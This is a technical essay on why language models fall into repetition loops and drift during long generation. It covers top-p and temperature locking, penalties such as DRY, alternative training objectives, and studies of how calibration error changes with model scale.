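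Sampling can escape a loop if even one of its tokens is uncertain. Suppose one token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 0.8 and its nearest rival has 0.12. Top-p keeps only these two and repeats the token 87% of the time. If these probabilities stay fixed, the loop has only a 6% chance of repeating 20 more times. But self-reinforcement also raises the probabilities of uncertain tokens in the loop, so a loop that could have ended early may become hard to escape later.

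Lowering the temperature makes locking easier. A token with probability 0.823 has odds of 4.65 to 1. A temperature of 0.7 raises those odds to at least 9 to 1, a probability of at least 0.9, so top-p at 0.9 locks the token once its original probability reaches 0.823, and sometimes earlier. This holds when the program applies temperature before top-p, as Hugging Face's transformers library does by default. By default, llama.cpp applies top-p first, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

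Chen and Wang measured locking in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated sentences and short structured snippets up to 200 times and calculated what each decoding rule would do. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the snippets, depending on the model, were locked for the last ten copies, while none were with pure sampling. The lock criteria also apply to base models, but a base model might reach the thresholds earlier or later.

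A loop can also last for thousands of tokens without locking. After 200 copies, the typical chance that pure sampling would break the loop during the next copy was about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only about 1 in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. Chen and Wang also made 360 requests per setting to two models for tables, lists, JSON and similar output, and counted the loops that ran to the 3,000-token limit.

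| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings (temperature 0.6 with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Truncation added some loops, but most of the difference came from the low temperature.

### Penalising repetition

Many programs also offer penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Subtracting d from a token's raw score divides its odds by e to the power d. The repeating token, with probability 0.99, has odds of 99 to 1. Top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes every other token until those odds fall below 9 to 1, which takes a penalty of about 2.4.

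A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, however often. A typical value of 1 would reduce the odds to 36 to 1, and the loop would continue. A frequency penalty grows with each appearance. At 0.5 per appearance, it reaches 2.5 after five copies, just enough to break the loop. A repetition penalty applies to tokens that have appeared, dividing their positive scores by a constant such as 1.1 and multiplying their negative scores by it. Its strength therefore depends on where zero falls among the scores, even though adding the same number to every score would leave the unpenalized probabilities unchanged.

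A penalty's effect on a long loop depends mainly on whether it keeps growing. After 200 copies, the typical odds of a repeating token in Chen and Wang's models were between 400 to 1 and 66 million to 1, far too high for a fixed presence penalty to overcome. A frequency penalty also stops growing if it counts only the last 64 tokens, as llama.cpp does by default. In ten of the eleven models, presence penalties of 1 left 77% to 100% of snippets locked under top-p, and frequency penalties with the 64-token window left 56% to 99% locked. A frequency penalty over the whole context unlocked all of them by the end.

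But the full frequency penalty also applies to full stops, line breaks and the word "the". Even with a small frequency penalty, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 43% of the items requested in Chen and Wang's structured prompts, down from 66%.

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", is a more selective penalty that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed in 2024. It looks for an earlier passage that matches the end of the current text and penalises only the token that came next in that passage. With the default settings, if the match is n tokens long and n is at least 2,

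penalty = 0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻²

A match of four tokens gives a penalty of 2.45, and a match of ten gives about 70, which effectively rules the token out. A loop therefore seldom completes a second copy.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, compared DRY with the other penalties on three small tuned models at temperature 1 without truncation. They measured how often a newly sampled token extended a repeat of an earlier sequence at least four tokens long. This happened at 12.4% of steps without a penalty, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 9.7% with a frequency penalty, 8.3% with a repetition penalty and 6.5% with DRY. They don't give the rate for human text, so it isn't clear whether 6.5% is too high or too low. The common settings of temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 together raised the rate on two of the models from 10.6% to 13.6%.

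#### Formatting and DRY's blind spot

Tables and dialogue reuse the same punctuation constantly, so DRY stops matching repeated text at certain "breaker" characters, by default line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, and never penalises them. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers, the share of steps at which DRY penalised necessary formatting rose from 1.2% to 28.4%. With the breakers in place, human raters preferred DRY's formatting to that of a repetition penalty in 64% of comparisons and preferred the repetition penalty's in 8%.

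Chen and Wang found that DRY's breakers also keep it from stopping some loops. If a loop never goes more than six tokens without a breaker, a match can't be longer than five tokens, and the penalty never exceeds 4.3 no matter how many times the loop repeats. In their tests, DRY left 61% of such loops locked. With eight tokens between breakers, the penalty can reach 13.1, and only 0.2% stayed locked in the tests. Short lines of quoted dialogue are among the texts most at risk, which matters for fiction.

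One solution is a count term that ignores DRY's sequence breakers. It counts how many times the last 24 tokens have already appeared followed by the candidate token. The penalty is 0.8 at two occurrences and triples with each further one. The term can be added to DRY or replace DRY's penalty for long matches. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 loops ran to the length limit with the default settings, 150 with DRY, one with the count term alone, and none with both penalties.

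#### Reasoning accuracy

The count term also avoids most of the harm that DRY does to reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500, a harder set.

| Model and test | Default | DRY | DRY with count term | Count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 83.2 |
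| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 49.2 |

Working through a problem means copying expressions from one line to the next, and DRY starts to penalise the copying at the third token. In one case Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave its final answer as (a + 5)(a + 2).

Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 92.0% on GSM8K with DRY, 92.1% without it, and 88.4% with a repetition penalty. They limited DRY's lookback to 1,024 tokens, whereas Chen and Wang used 4,096. This explains at most part of the gap between the two studies, because Qwen3-4B was still 9.2 points below its default on MATH-500 with the shorter range. The larger model or the easier test may account for the rest.

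None of these penalties distinguish loops from intentional repetition, such as a refrain. When Chen and Wang asked two models for verbatim repetition, such as a chorus after each verse, the models complied more than 90% of the time by default but only about 10% of the time with DRY. When a task required copying a fixed note into every record, the models added extra spaces to later copies, which avoided the penalty but made the copies inexact. A base model continuing a song or a lease under DRY would presumably have the same problem.

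### What truncation does to fidelity

Truncation removes only unlikely tokens at each step, but over a long text it excludes nearly everything that people write. Suppose a model's probabilities are exactly right and top-p discards an average of 2% of the probability at each step. People then choose a discarded token at 2% of steps, so only 1.8% of 200-token human passages and one in 600 million 1,000-token passages contain no such token. The truncated sampler could never produce any of the others. By the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities of whole texts, pure sampling from this model would be perfect and top-p about as bad as possible.

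Holtzman and colleagues scored decoding methods based on how well a classifier could separate machine text from human text, using human ratings and the model's probabilities. Top-k and top-p scored almost zero, although people liked their output, because truncation gives most human text zero probability. After the team mixed a tenth of the original probabilities back in, top-p scored highest at 0.97, and pure sampling scored 0.67.

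This all-or-nothing comparison is stricter than most purposes require. On the measures in Holtzman's table, top-p sampling at 0.95 resembles human text much better than pure sampling does, because GPT-2's probabilities were inaccurate. Truncation improves fidelity in some respects and reduces it in others, and the balance depends on what is in the tail of the distribution.

A model may well give the tail of its distribution the right total probability but favor the wrong words within it. Suppose people give a new character in a story an unusual surname 5% of the time. A model can learn that rate without learning which unusual surnames suit a fisherman in Galway. Sampling from the tail then produces the right number of unusual surnames, but many of them don't fit. Truncation removes the good ones along with the bad, so every character has a common name. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model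 Desmoothing* does not settle which kinds of text, or whose language, truncation excludes in this way. Dialect, misspelling and poetry seem likely candidates, because they often contain words to which a model gives low probability.

Readers' preferences aren't a good guide to this loss. In Basu and colleagues' study, 43 people rated 300-token continuations best when the average surprise was 3 bits per token, and more than half of them took those texts for human. The human continuation of the Shannon passage was far less predictable, averaging 5.3 bits. Lowering the temperature also makes text more predictable, and Cao and colleagues measured how much this increases log loss on human text.

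Some apparent derailments are correct predictions, such as when a blog story ends and a comment section follows. If a model gives the end-of-document token 1% probability after each paragraph, pure sampling ends the story after 100 paragraphs on average. Top-p may discard that token every time, so the story continues until it reaches the program's length limit, well past where a human author would have stopped.

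## Can a different way of training remove the problem?

Decoding rules can only work with the probabilities that the model provides. Since at least 2015, researchers have tried to improve those probabilities by changing how the model is trained, either replacing next-token prediction or adding something to it.

### Training on the model's own tokens

The obvious remedy for exposure bias is to let the model read its own output during training. Bengio and colleagues did this with scheduled sampling. At each position in a training text, the program randomly chooses whether the context gets the human author's token or one the model has just sampled. The probability of choosing the model's token starts near zero, because the model's early samples are close to random, and rises as training continues. The target for the next prediction is always the human author's token.

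On image captions, the method raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6, and the team won a captioning competition with it in 2015. A model that read only its own tokens during training scored 11.2. Substituting random words for the model's samples gave 29.2, so part of the gain came from adding noise to the context.

Keeping the human sentence as the target while the model continues from its own words can teach it to repeat itself. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a training sentence that reads "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk" so far, the target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" again.

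Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the fault is more general. A training method is consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it would recover the true probabilities. Next-token training is consistent and scheduled sampling isn't. Suppose that half of all documents read "hot soup" and the other half "cold beer" (an invented case), and that the program keeps the human's first word with probability ε. When it keeps "hot", the next word is always "soup". When it replaces the first word with a sample that happens to be "hot", the next word still comes from the original document, so it is "soup" only half the time. The model therefore learns

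P(soup after hot) = ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0.5

With ε at 0.5 this is 0.75, and when the model starts with "hot", it writes "hot beer" a quarter of the time. As ε falls to zero, the best model under this objective ignores the first word completely, so a mistake in the first word would not affect the second. Huszár suspects that scheduled sampling did well on captions partly because training stopped before it converged.

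Scheduled sampling is also slow. A transformer can normally train on every position of a document at once because the whole context is known in advance, but *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the original method has to sample each token before it can move to the next. The idea is still used in speech synthesis, where models tend to talk faster and faster during long utterances. *Bridging the gap between training and inference in LM-based TTS models* (2025) avoids some of the extra training time by mixing in tokens that the model generated in an earlier pass.

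### Rewarding whole texts

Rohatgi and colleagues' result, that any objective which adds up per-token losses can lose a factor of length, is a reason to score whole texts instead. Ranzato and colleagues did so with reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete text, a formula such as BLEU gives it a reward, and training minimises

loss = −(average reward of the texts that the model writes)

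Training makes a text's words more likely if the text earns more than the expected reward, and less likely if it earns less. This never worked when training started from a random network, because a random string of words from a vocabulary of about 10,000 almost never earns a reward to learn from. So the team began with ordinary training, then applied the reward to only the last two or three words of each text, and gradually extended it back to the beginning.

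The gains were one to three points on each of three tasks, with translation rising from 17.7 to 20.7 BLEU. But the model improved on the score it was trained for and not necessarily on others. For summaries, training on ROUGE (which counts how many of the reference's word pairs the output contains) lowered BLEU from 8.2 to 5.8.

These outputs were at most 25 words long, and each had a human reference to compare with. A story opening has countless good continuations, so overlap with the one its author wrote is a poor measure of the others. The objective also conflicts more fundamentally with simulation, because the average reward is highest when the model always writes the top-scoring text. If people end half their letters with "Yours" and half with "Best", and "Yours" scores very slightly higher, the ideal model under this objective never writes "Best".

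### Training against a critic

Adversarial training, used in generative adversarial networks (GANs), replaces the fixed reward with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated text from human text. The generator is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its text for human text. In principle this suits simulation much better than a fixed reward, because the discriminator could only guess if the generator matched human writing exactly. It also catches errors that barely affect log loss, such as Greenblatt's stray token, which a discriminator would detect in nearly every 1,000-token rollout. Huszár argues more generally that log loss mainly penalizes a model for missing things that people write, and much less for writing things that they don't.

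In practice, text GANs did worse than ordinary training. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) argue in *Language GANs Falling Short* that earlier successes came from measuring only the quality of each sample. One popular test used artificial data from a small network with known probabilities and scored each model's samples by their average surprise under that network, where lower is better. An early GAN called SeqGAN scored 8.74 and an ordinary model 9.40. But lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50, and a temperature near zero improved it to 4.58, even though the model then wrote the same sequence every time.

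Caccia and colleagues ran each model at many temperatures and compared quality at equal diversity. On both the artificial data and news text, ordinary training beat every GAN trained with reinforcement learning, at every level of diversity. One adversarial-style method matched it on the artificial data, but with a much more complicated procedure. If anything, the comparison favoured the GANs, because the researchers tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only 50 of the ordinary model. The best GANs were those that had trained longest on next-token prediction and then changed least during adversarial training. Entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, so GANs had probably been gaining quality much as a model does at a lower temperature.

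Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias matters less than the difficulty of training a GAN on text. I'd put less weight on their claim about exposure bias, since their samples were single sentences, where errors have little room to accumulate. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later narrowed the gap between GANs and ordinary training. Its samples were slightly more consistent as a whole than those from ordinary training, but less consistent between neighbouring words.

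### Penalising repeats

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, kept next-token prediction and added a penalty to it. At each step,

loss = −log P(correct token) − α × sum of log(1 − P(c)) over the tokens c in C

where C contains every token that has already appeared in the context, except the correct next one. If the model gives an earlier word a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 0.11 times α. At 0.9 it is 2.30 times α.

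The context in this training is still only human text, so a second stage uses the model's own output. The model continues a 50-token opening for 100 tokens by greedy decoding, and the penalty applies to each token that belongs to a repeated sequence. This stage took only 1,500 updates, half of them ordinary ones. The table shows the results on Wikitext-103.

| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences, greedy | Same, beam search | Perplexity |
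|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | |

The second stage alone removed most of the repetition without harming perplexity, which is consistent with the theory. It did the same for GPT-2, where duplicates fell from 50.6% to 4.2%.

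Welleck and colleagues take this as evidence that the likelihood objective is at fault. They also note that the ordinary model's top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word did so only 49% of the time. But a perfect model would probably show a gap too. Suppose "the", which usually appears in the previous 128 words, were the most likely next word at many positions, with a probability of 0.3. It would be the top prediction at all of them but the actual next word at only 30%.

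The penalty on human text also makes good probabilities worse. Suppose that one earlier word really does come next 30% of the time. With α at 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of

0.3 / (0.3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.18

so this objective is inconsistent as well, and more data wouldn't help. The penalty on the model's own text doesn't distinguish a chorus from a loop either.

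Crowd workers preferred beam-search text from the model trained with both penalties to top-p text from the ordinary model in 59% of comparisons, which wasn't statistically significant. Language researchers preferred it in 83%, but they made a limited number of judgments. Changing the decoding rule, which requires no retraining, had already delivered much of the benefit.

### Learning away from an early checkpoint

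Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, found that early in training, a GPT-2 model predicted a word already in its context at about 90% of positions, and that it learned to predict new words only later. The experiment used just 1,000 passages, so the pattern may be less extreme in real pretraining.

Their method saves an early copy of the model and freezes it. A second copy continues training, and at some positions the program adds the two copies' scores together:

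score = new model's score + 4 × early model's score

It does this only where the early model predicts a repeat and the human author wrote a new word. If the early model scores the repeated word 2 points higher there, the new model has to score the correct word more than 8 points higher for that word to end up ahead. The new model therefore learns to strongly disfavour unwarranted repeats, and after training it generates text without the early model.

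Under greedy decoding on Wikitext-103, the new training reduced the share of tokens that had appeared in the previous 128 from 83% to 62%, compared with 46% in human text, but loops still occurred. With top-p sampling, the ordinary model was already at 48%, but the newly trained model scored higher on MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human text (34 against 21, where human text scores 100). Guan and Huang didn't have human readers judge the output.

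Researchers also tried changing the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia passages fell into loops in 60% of greedy continuations. The rate rose to 96% when each training passage consisted of 30 unrelated sentences, but fell below 2% when nearby sentences also shared almost no words. Changing the training data can nearly eliminate loops, but a model cannot learn coherence from passages of unrelated sentences.

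### Entering a loop and staying in it

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, treat getting into a loop and staying there as separate problems. Their interest is in pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it. After pruning and a round of tuning, the share of Llama's top-p continuations dominated by one repeated phrase rose from 5.9% to between 12% and 15%. They estimate the chance of such a text as at most

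P(loop takes over) ≤ R × ρ^L

where R is the chance of entering a loop at all, ρ the highest chance of staying in it for another token, and L the number of tokens it must last. (This assumes that a text enters only once.) If R is 0.2, ρ is 0.99 and L is 50, the limit is 12%. Halving R halves it, while lowering ρ to 0.95 cuts it to 1.5%. In a locked loop ρ is 1, and the only way to lower it is to make some alternative likely enough to survive truncation.

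To test how much a loop depends on its first tokens, the team found where each loop began in the unpruned model's text, replaced the first two tokens with other likely ones, and let the model continue. Loops fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding. The greedy result is more informative, because under sampling, regenerating the rest of the text would have removed some loops even without the replacement.

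Their training has two parts: FOCUS, which makes the pruned model less likely to enter loops, and RePAIR, which makes it less likely to stay in them. FOCUS trains the pruned model to match the original model's probabilities, with extra weight on tokens to which the original gives high probability, so that less probability leaks to tokens the original would hardly ever choose. RePAIR cuts a looping text just before the first repeat, has the original model write a better continuation, and trains the pruned model to prefer that continuation by a set margin.

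With a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, the two together cut loops in 100-token continuations from 7.3% to 0.57%. FOCUS alone reached 1.73%, so it accounted for most of the reduction. Unlikelihood training and DITTO, added to plain matching, only reached about 5.3%. But perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.1, an increase of 0.064 in log loss per token, which is about six times the increase from Greenblatt's stray token. With Llama-2-13B, duplicate four-word sequences fell to 0.8%, below the 1.1% in human text, so the model was repeating itself too little. A language model acting as judge preferred FOCUS 40.1% of the time and plain matching 40.1% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

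### Pretraining on rollouts

Most recent work that brings reinforcement learning into pretraining has aims other than preventing degeneration. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason before each prediction and rewards it for getting the next token right. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does something similar with the next stretch of text. Both still use human documents as the target, so the model is trained to reason about human text, not to continue its own.

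*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The group, at Meta, had a 1.4-billion-parameter base model write 128-token continuations of web documents. A stronger, already tuned model compared these with the original continuation, and sometimes with its own rewrite of the original, judging mainly which was more coherent. Training then moved the base model towards the preferred text and away from the rejected text. Its writing was judged better than that of a model with standard pretraining in up to 86.3% of quality comparisons.

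That is a large gain on open-ended text, but the standard is now the judge's preferences instead of human writing. The rewrites are meant to steer the model away from poor or unsafe documents, which a faithful simulator would have to reproduce. The method also requires an existing strong model, and 128 tokens is too short to show much about drift.

### Why next-token training survived

Compute is a large part of the reason base models are trained on next-token prediction instead of on rewards for whole texts. One pass over a 1,000-token document gives the network 1,000 predictions to learn from, each with a known answer. Generating a 1,000-token rollout takes 1,000 sequential steps, and a reward for the whole text is a single number. Over trillions of tokens, this difference is enormous. *RLP* (2025) adds that next-token prediction fits left-to-right generation and gives strong results on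 later tasks.

Next-token training also rewards a model for matching the distribution of real text, whereas scheduled sampling, fixed rewards and the unlikelihood penalty favor a different distribution. GANs aim to match the real distribution in principle, but they were hard to train and performed worse than ordinary models sampled at an adjusted temperature. The penalties greatly reduce loops under greedy decoding, where loops are worst, but they are less needed with sampling. There is little evidence that any of these methods prevents topic drift, because nearly all the tests stopped at 500 tokens or fewer.

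The successes that took the least computation, such as Welleck's 1,500 updates, came from briefly training the model on its own text after ordinary pretraining. Developers now do something similar on a much larger scale when they turn base models into assistants, though with different goals.

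## Do larger base models stay coherent for longer?

Developers kept next-token training and made the networks and datasets larger. Both changes lower log loss on human text. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would write perfect rollouts, so larger base models should eventually stay coherent for longer. Cao and colleagues measured the rate of improvement and found that it is very slow for prose.

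The study tested 19 base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and 5,000 solutions to programming contests. For each text, the model received the first 128 tokens of the human version, plus the writing prompt or programming problem where there was one, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens by pure sampling.

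For articles and stories, the entropy of the models' own text rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, while their log loss on human text stayed flat. For code, the entropy rose more slowly in larger models.

A large model can still write better text than a small one. Suppose a small model has a log loss of 2.8 on human stories and a large one 2.2, and the entropy of both rises by 1 over a rollout (invented numbers). The large model ends at 3.2 and the small one at 3.8, so the large model's text is better throughout but gets worse just as quickly. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is why people use about as much truncation with large models as with small ones.

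### How fast the error shrinks

To compare sizes, the team computed one number for each model and kind of text:

calibration error = average entropy per step on the model's own text − average log loss on human text

Within a model family, this error was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power, called the scaling exponent. An exponent of −0.10 means that a model ten times as large has 79% as much error, and an exponent of 0 means that size doesn't affect the error.

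The exponents averaged about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, so these exponents would leave it with 78% of the smallest model's error on prose and 22% on code.

The averages combine older and newer model families, whose exponents differ. For prose, the exponent was around 0 for Llama 2 and Pythia but about −0.13 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which would roughly halve the error over a 144-fold increase in size. Cutting the error tenfold would take a model about 50 million times larger at −0.13 and ten billion times larger at −0.10. For code, at the newer families' exponent of −0.35, it would take a model about 720 times larger.

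Cao and colleagues guess that the newer model families do better because of their training data, especially a late stage of pretraining on cleaner and less varied text. If so, part of the gain comes from narrowing the range of documents the model simulates, and making the same model larger wouldn't produce that part.

### Tokens seen only once

Cao and colleagues use a very simple model of derailment to explain why prose improves so slowly. In it, a language model counts how often each token occurs among m training tokens and then writes by drawing tokens at those frequencies. It continues normally as long as every token in its context occurred at least twice in training. Once it writes a token that occurred only once, it has too little data on that token to continue normally, and the rest of the text comes from a derailed state with higher entropy.

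If q is the chance of writing a once-seen token at each step and C is the extra entropy of the derailed state, the average entropy at position t is approximately

Hₜ ≈ H₀ + q × t × C

as long as q × t is small. With a q of 1 in 2,000 and a C of 3, about 5% of texts have derailed by token 100, and the average entropy has risen by 0.15. By token 1,000 about 39% have derailed, and the average has risen by 1.2. Each single text is either fine or ruined, but the average climbs smoothly.

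An average can combine very different texts, as in samples from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The team sorted excerpts of the model's Wikipedia continuations into 32 groups by entropy. The lowest group included a list of storm names and a passage about an episode of *The Office* with an entropy of 0.07. The team describes such texts as repetitive or copied from the training data. The highest group included a jumble of code fragments and stray characters with an entropy of 7.6, about as uncertain as a choice between 2,000 equally likely tokens. These excerpts are extremes, so they don't show how often rollouts collapse.

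The size of q depends on how often rare words occur. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the word of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/rᵃ. If a is 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. If a is 1.5, it occurs about a thirtieth as often, so rare words make up much less of the text.

A word typically occurs once in m tokens if its probability is about 1/m. Under the power law, such words have ranks of around m^(1/a), so the number of once-seen words also grows in proportion to m^(1/a). Dividing by the m tokens in the training data gives

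q ≈ constant × m^(1/a − 1)

For a = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times more data cuts the chance of derailing to a tenth. For a = 1.1, the exponent is −0.09, and the same increase in data cuts the chance by slightly less than half. For a = 1.01, it cuts the chance by only 7%, because new rare words appear almost as fast as the model learns the old ones.

The team measured a for each dataset and compared the predicted exponents with the ones they had observed.

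| Text | Power-law exponent a | Predicted scaling exponent | Observed, Llama 2 and Pythia | Observed, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Contest code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

In this simple model, a text runs for 1/q tokens on average before it derails. With ten times the scale, a story would run 26% longer before derailing, and a program a little over twice as long.

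### Doubts about the explanation

The prediction for Wikipedia has no clear meaning. When a is below 1, the probabilities of an infinite list of words can't add up to one, so the formula doesn't apply.

The tokens in the model also can't be literal tokens, because a real vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 of them, and nearly all appear many times in a training set of trillions of tokens. Cao and colleagues suppose that ideas in text follow a similar power law, so that some subjects always appear only once in the training data. This is plausible, but they measured a on the 5,000 most common tokens, and rare ideas may not follow the same curve.

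A more serious problem is that human text should put unfamiliar words into the context at least as often as the model's own writing does. I. J. Good showed that the share of new human text made up of words absent from the training data is about equal to the share of the training text made up of words that occur only once. If unfamiliar words were enough to derail a model, its log loss on human text would climb too, but it stays flat. The damage more likely comes from rare words in the wrong place. An author who introduces an obscure saint then writes things that fit that saint, which makes the following text easier to predict, whereas a model that picks the saint by chance has to invent the rest.

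The formula also concerns the amount of training data, while the measurements compare numbers of parameters. Cao and colleagues assume that the two grow together, but Pythia models of every size were trained on the same data. The theory gives no reason to expect larger models in such a family to do better on any kind of text.

Code also differs from prose in other ways, such as the short-range dependencies that Majumdar emphasises. With only three datasets, two of them prose, almost any difference between prose and code would match the pattern in the table. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more datasets to establish the link.

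Memorisation may also affect the measured exponents. The Wikipedia articles and stories are older than most of the models and are probably in their training data, and larger models usually memorise more. Suppose a model has memorised an article well enough to give each next token a probability of 0.95, so its log loss on the article is only 0.05. A rollout would still depart from the memorised text after about 20 tokens on average, and from there the model's entropy is that of ordinary writing. This makes the gap between entropy and log loss look large, especially for larger models, and would push the exponent towards zero. Testing on text written after the models were trained would avoid this problem.

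### Lower temperature and instruction tuning

Base models of every size tested accumulate errors, but people routinely get long, coherent texts from tuned models. To find out why, Cao and colleagues compared base models at temperatures from 1 down to 0.8 with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, excluding Pythia.

Lowering the temperature reduced entropy and increased log loss. The earlier example of "So long and thanks for" shows why, if we assume the model's four probabilities are exactly right. At temperature 1, entropy and log loss are both 1.21. At 0.8, entropy falls to 1.14 but log loss rises to 1.22, because the model now gives too little probability to "your" and "that", which people do write. Log loss therefore measures diversity, since a model can keep it low only by giving reasonable probability to everything in the human documents.

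Calibration error reached zero at about the same temperature for small and large models, as expected if their errors are about the same size.

Instruction tuning lowered entropy but raised log loss. In the Qwen2.5 family, both effects were stronger in larger models, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. In the Llama 3 family, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error instead, and the team suspects a fault in the tokenizer setup. They also say the relation to model size doesn't hold across families.

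The tuned model's text stays coherent for longer partly because the model now assigns too little probability to many of the things people write. For a simulator, that loss outweighs the gain in coherence.

### Correcting for future entropy

Cao and colleagues also proved that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their method builds on an idea from Braverman's team of applying the temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. This means raising the probability of each complete text to a power, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

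Suppose a model ends half its letters with "Yours" and half with "Best". After "Yours" it always writes "sincerely", and after "Best" it picks one of ten words with equal probability. Ordinary temperature has no effect, because every choice is either an even split or a certainty. But "Yours sincerely" has a probability of 50%, and each ending with "Best" has 5%. Applying temperature globally, by squaring these probabilities and rescaling them, raises "Yours sincerely" to 91%. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes low temperature as a local change to each token and the global version as a reweighting of whole trajectories.

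No program can rescale over every possible long text, because there are far too many. Cao and colleagues therefore use an approximation that works one token at a time:

new score of a token = (1 + b) × log P(token) − b × (expected entropy of the rest of the text after that token)

The new probabilities are proportional to e raised to these scores. A token loses probability if what follows it is unpredictable. Each position has its own number b, which sets the strength of the correction. With b at 1, the formula gives "Yours" a probability of 91%, the same as squaring does.

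Each b minimizes log loss on human text. Setting b to 0 leaves the model unchanged, so the correction can't make log loss worse. Choosing b this way also calibrates the model. At the best b, the slope of log loss with respect to b is zero, which happens only when the human's next token and the model's next token lead, on average, to equally surprising texts.

Suppose people end 60% of their letters with "Yours". The model's entropy over the whole ending is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and its log loss on human letters is 1.61. The best b is 0.18, which sets the model's probability of "Yours" to exactly 60%. Entropy then falls to 1.59, and log loss improves slightly, also to 1.59.

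The procedure starts from the last position and works backwards, since the entropy of the rest of the text depends on the corrections that come later. It needs a separate network to predict future entropy for each combination of position and candidate token. For 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 51 million networks, each trained on many sampled continuations. The proof assumes that their predictions are accurate. Cao and colleagues don't propose running the full procedure, but they suggest that looking only a few tokens ahead might give a usable approximation.

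The theorem also guarantees less than good text, since loops and nonsense can still cancel out in the average.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a related method that can be run in practice and draws approximately from the sharpened distribution over whole texts. It starts with one text, then repeatedly proposes a changed version and accepts or rejects it at random, with odds that depend on how probable the two versions are. After enough rounds, the texts follow the sharpened distribution.

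*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried this on Qwen3-4B-Base with problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, raising probabilities to the fourth power. With this method, 13.1% of answers ended in repetition, up from 6.7% with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6, and 22.4% had no final answer, up from 12.2%. This is expected because a loop is the most predictable way a text can continue, so any method that favours predictable continuations will favour loops too. A fourth power is also much stronger than calibration would require. Cao and colleagues' procedure chooses the strength by log loss on human text, which should guard against loops, but nobody has tested this.

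### Larger models do loop less

The evidence that scale helps is much stronger for repetition. Li and colleagues found that repetition fell with model size in the OPT family, though only up to 6.7 billion parameters, and Pipis and colleagues (2025) report that larger reasoning models also loop less.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested this on base models by asking for more facts than exist. One prompt begins "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", but there are only five. With greedy decoding, small Pythia models mostly repeated items they had already listed. Larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented more false ones. When the researchers removed the number 25 from the prompts, the average number of repeated items per list still fell with model size, from 16.4 to 9.7, while invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

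More training had a similar effect. After its first 2 to 4 billion training tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mainly repeated facts, but it did so less as training continued. Within a single list, models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. So a larger model seems to start repeating later, and in that sense stays coherent for longer.

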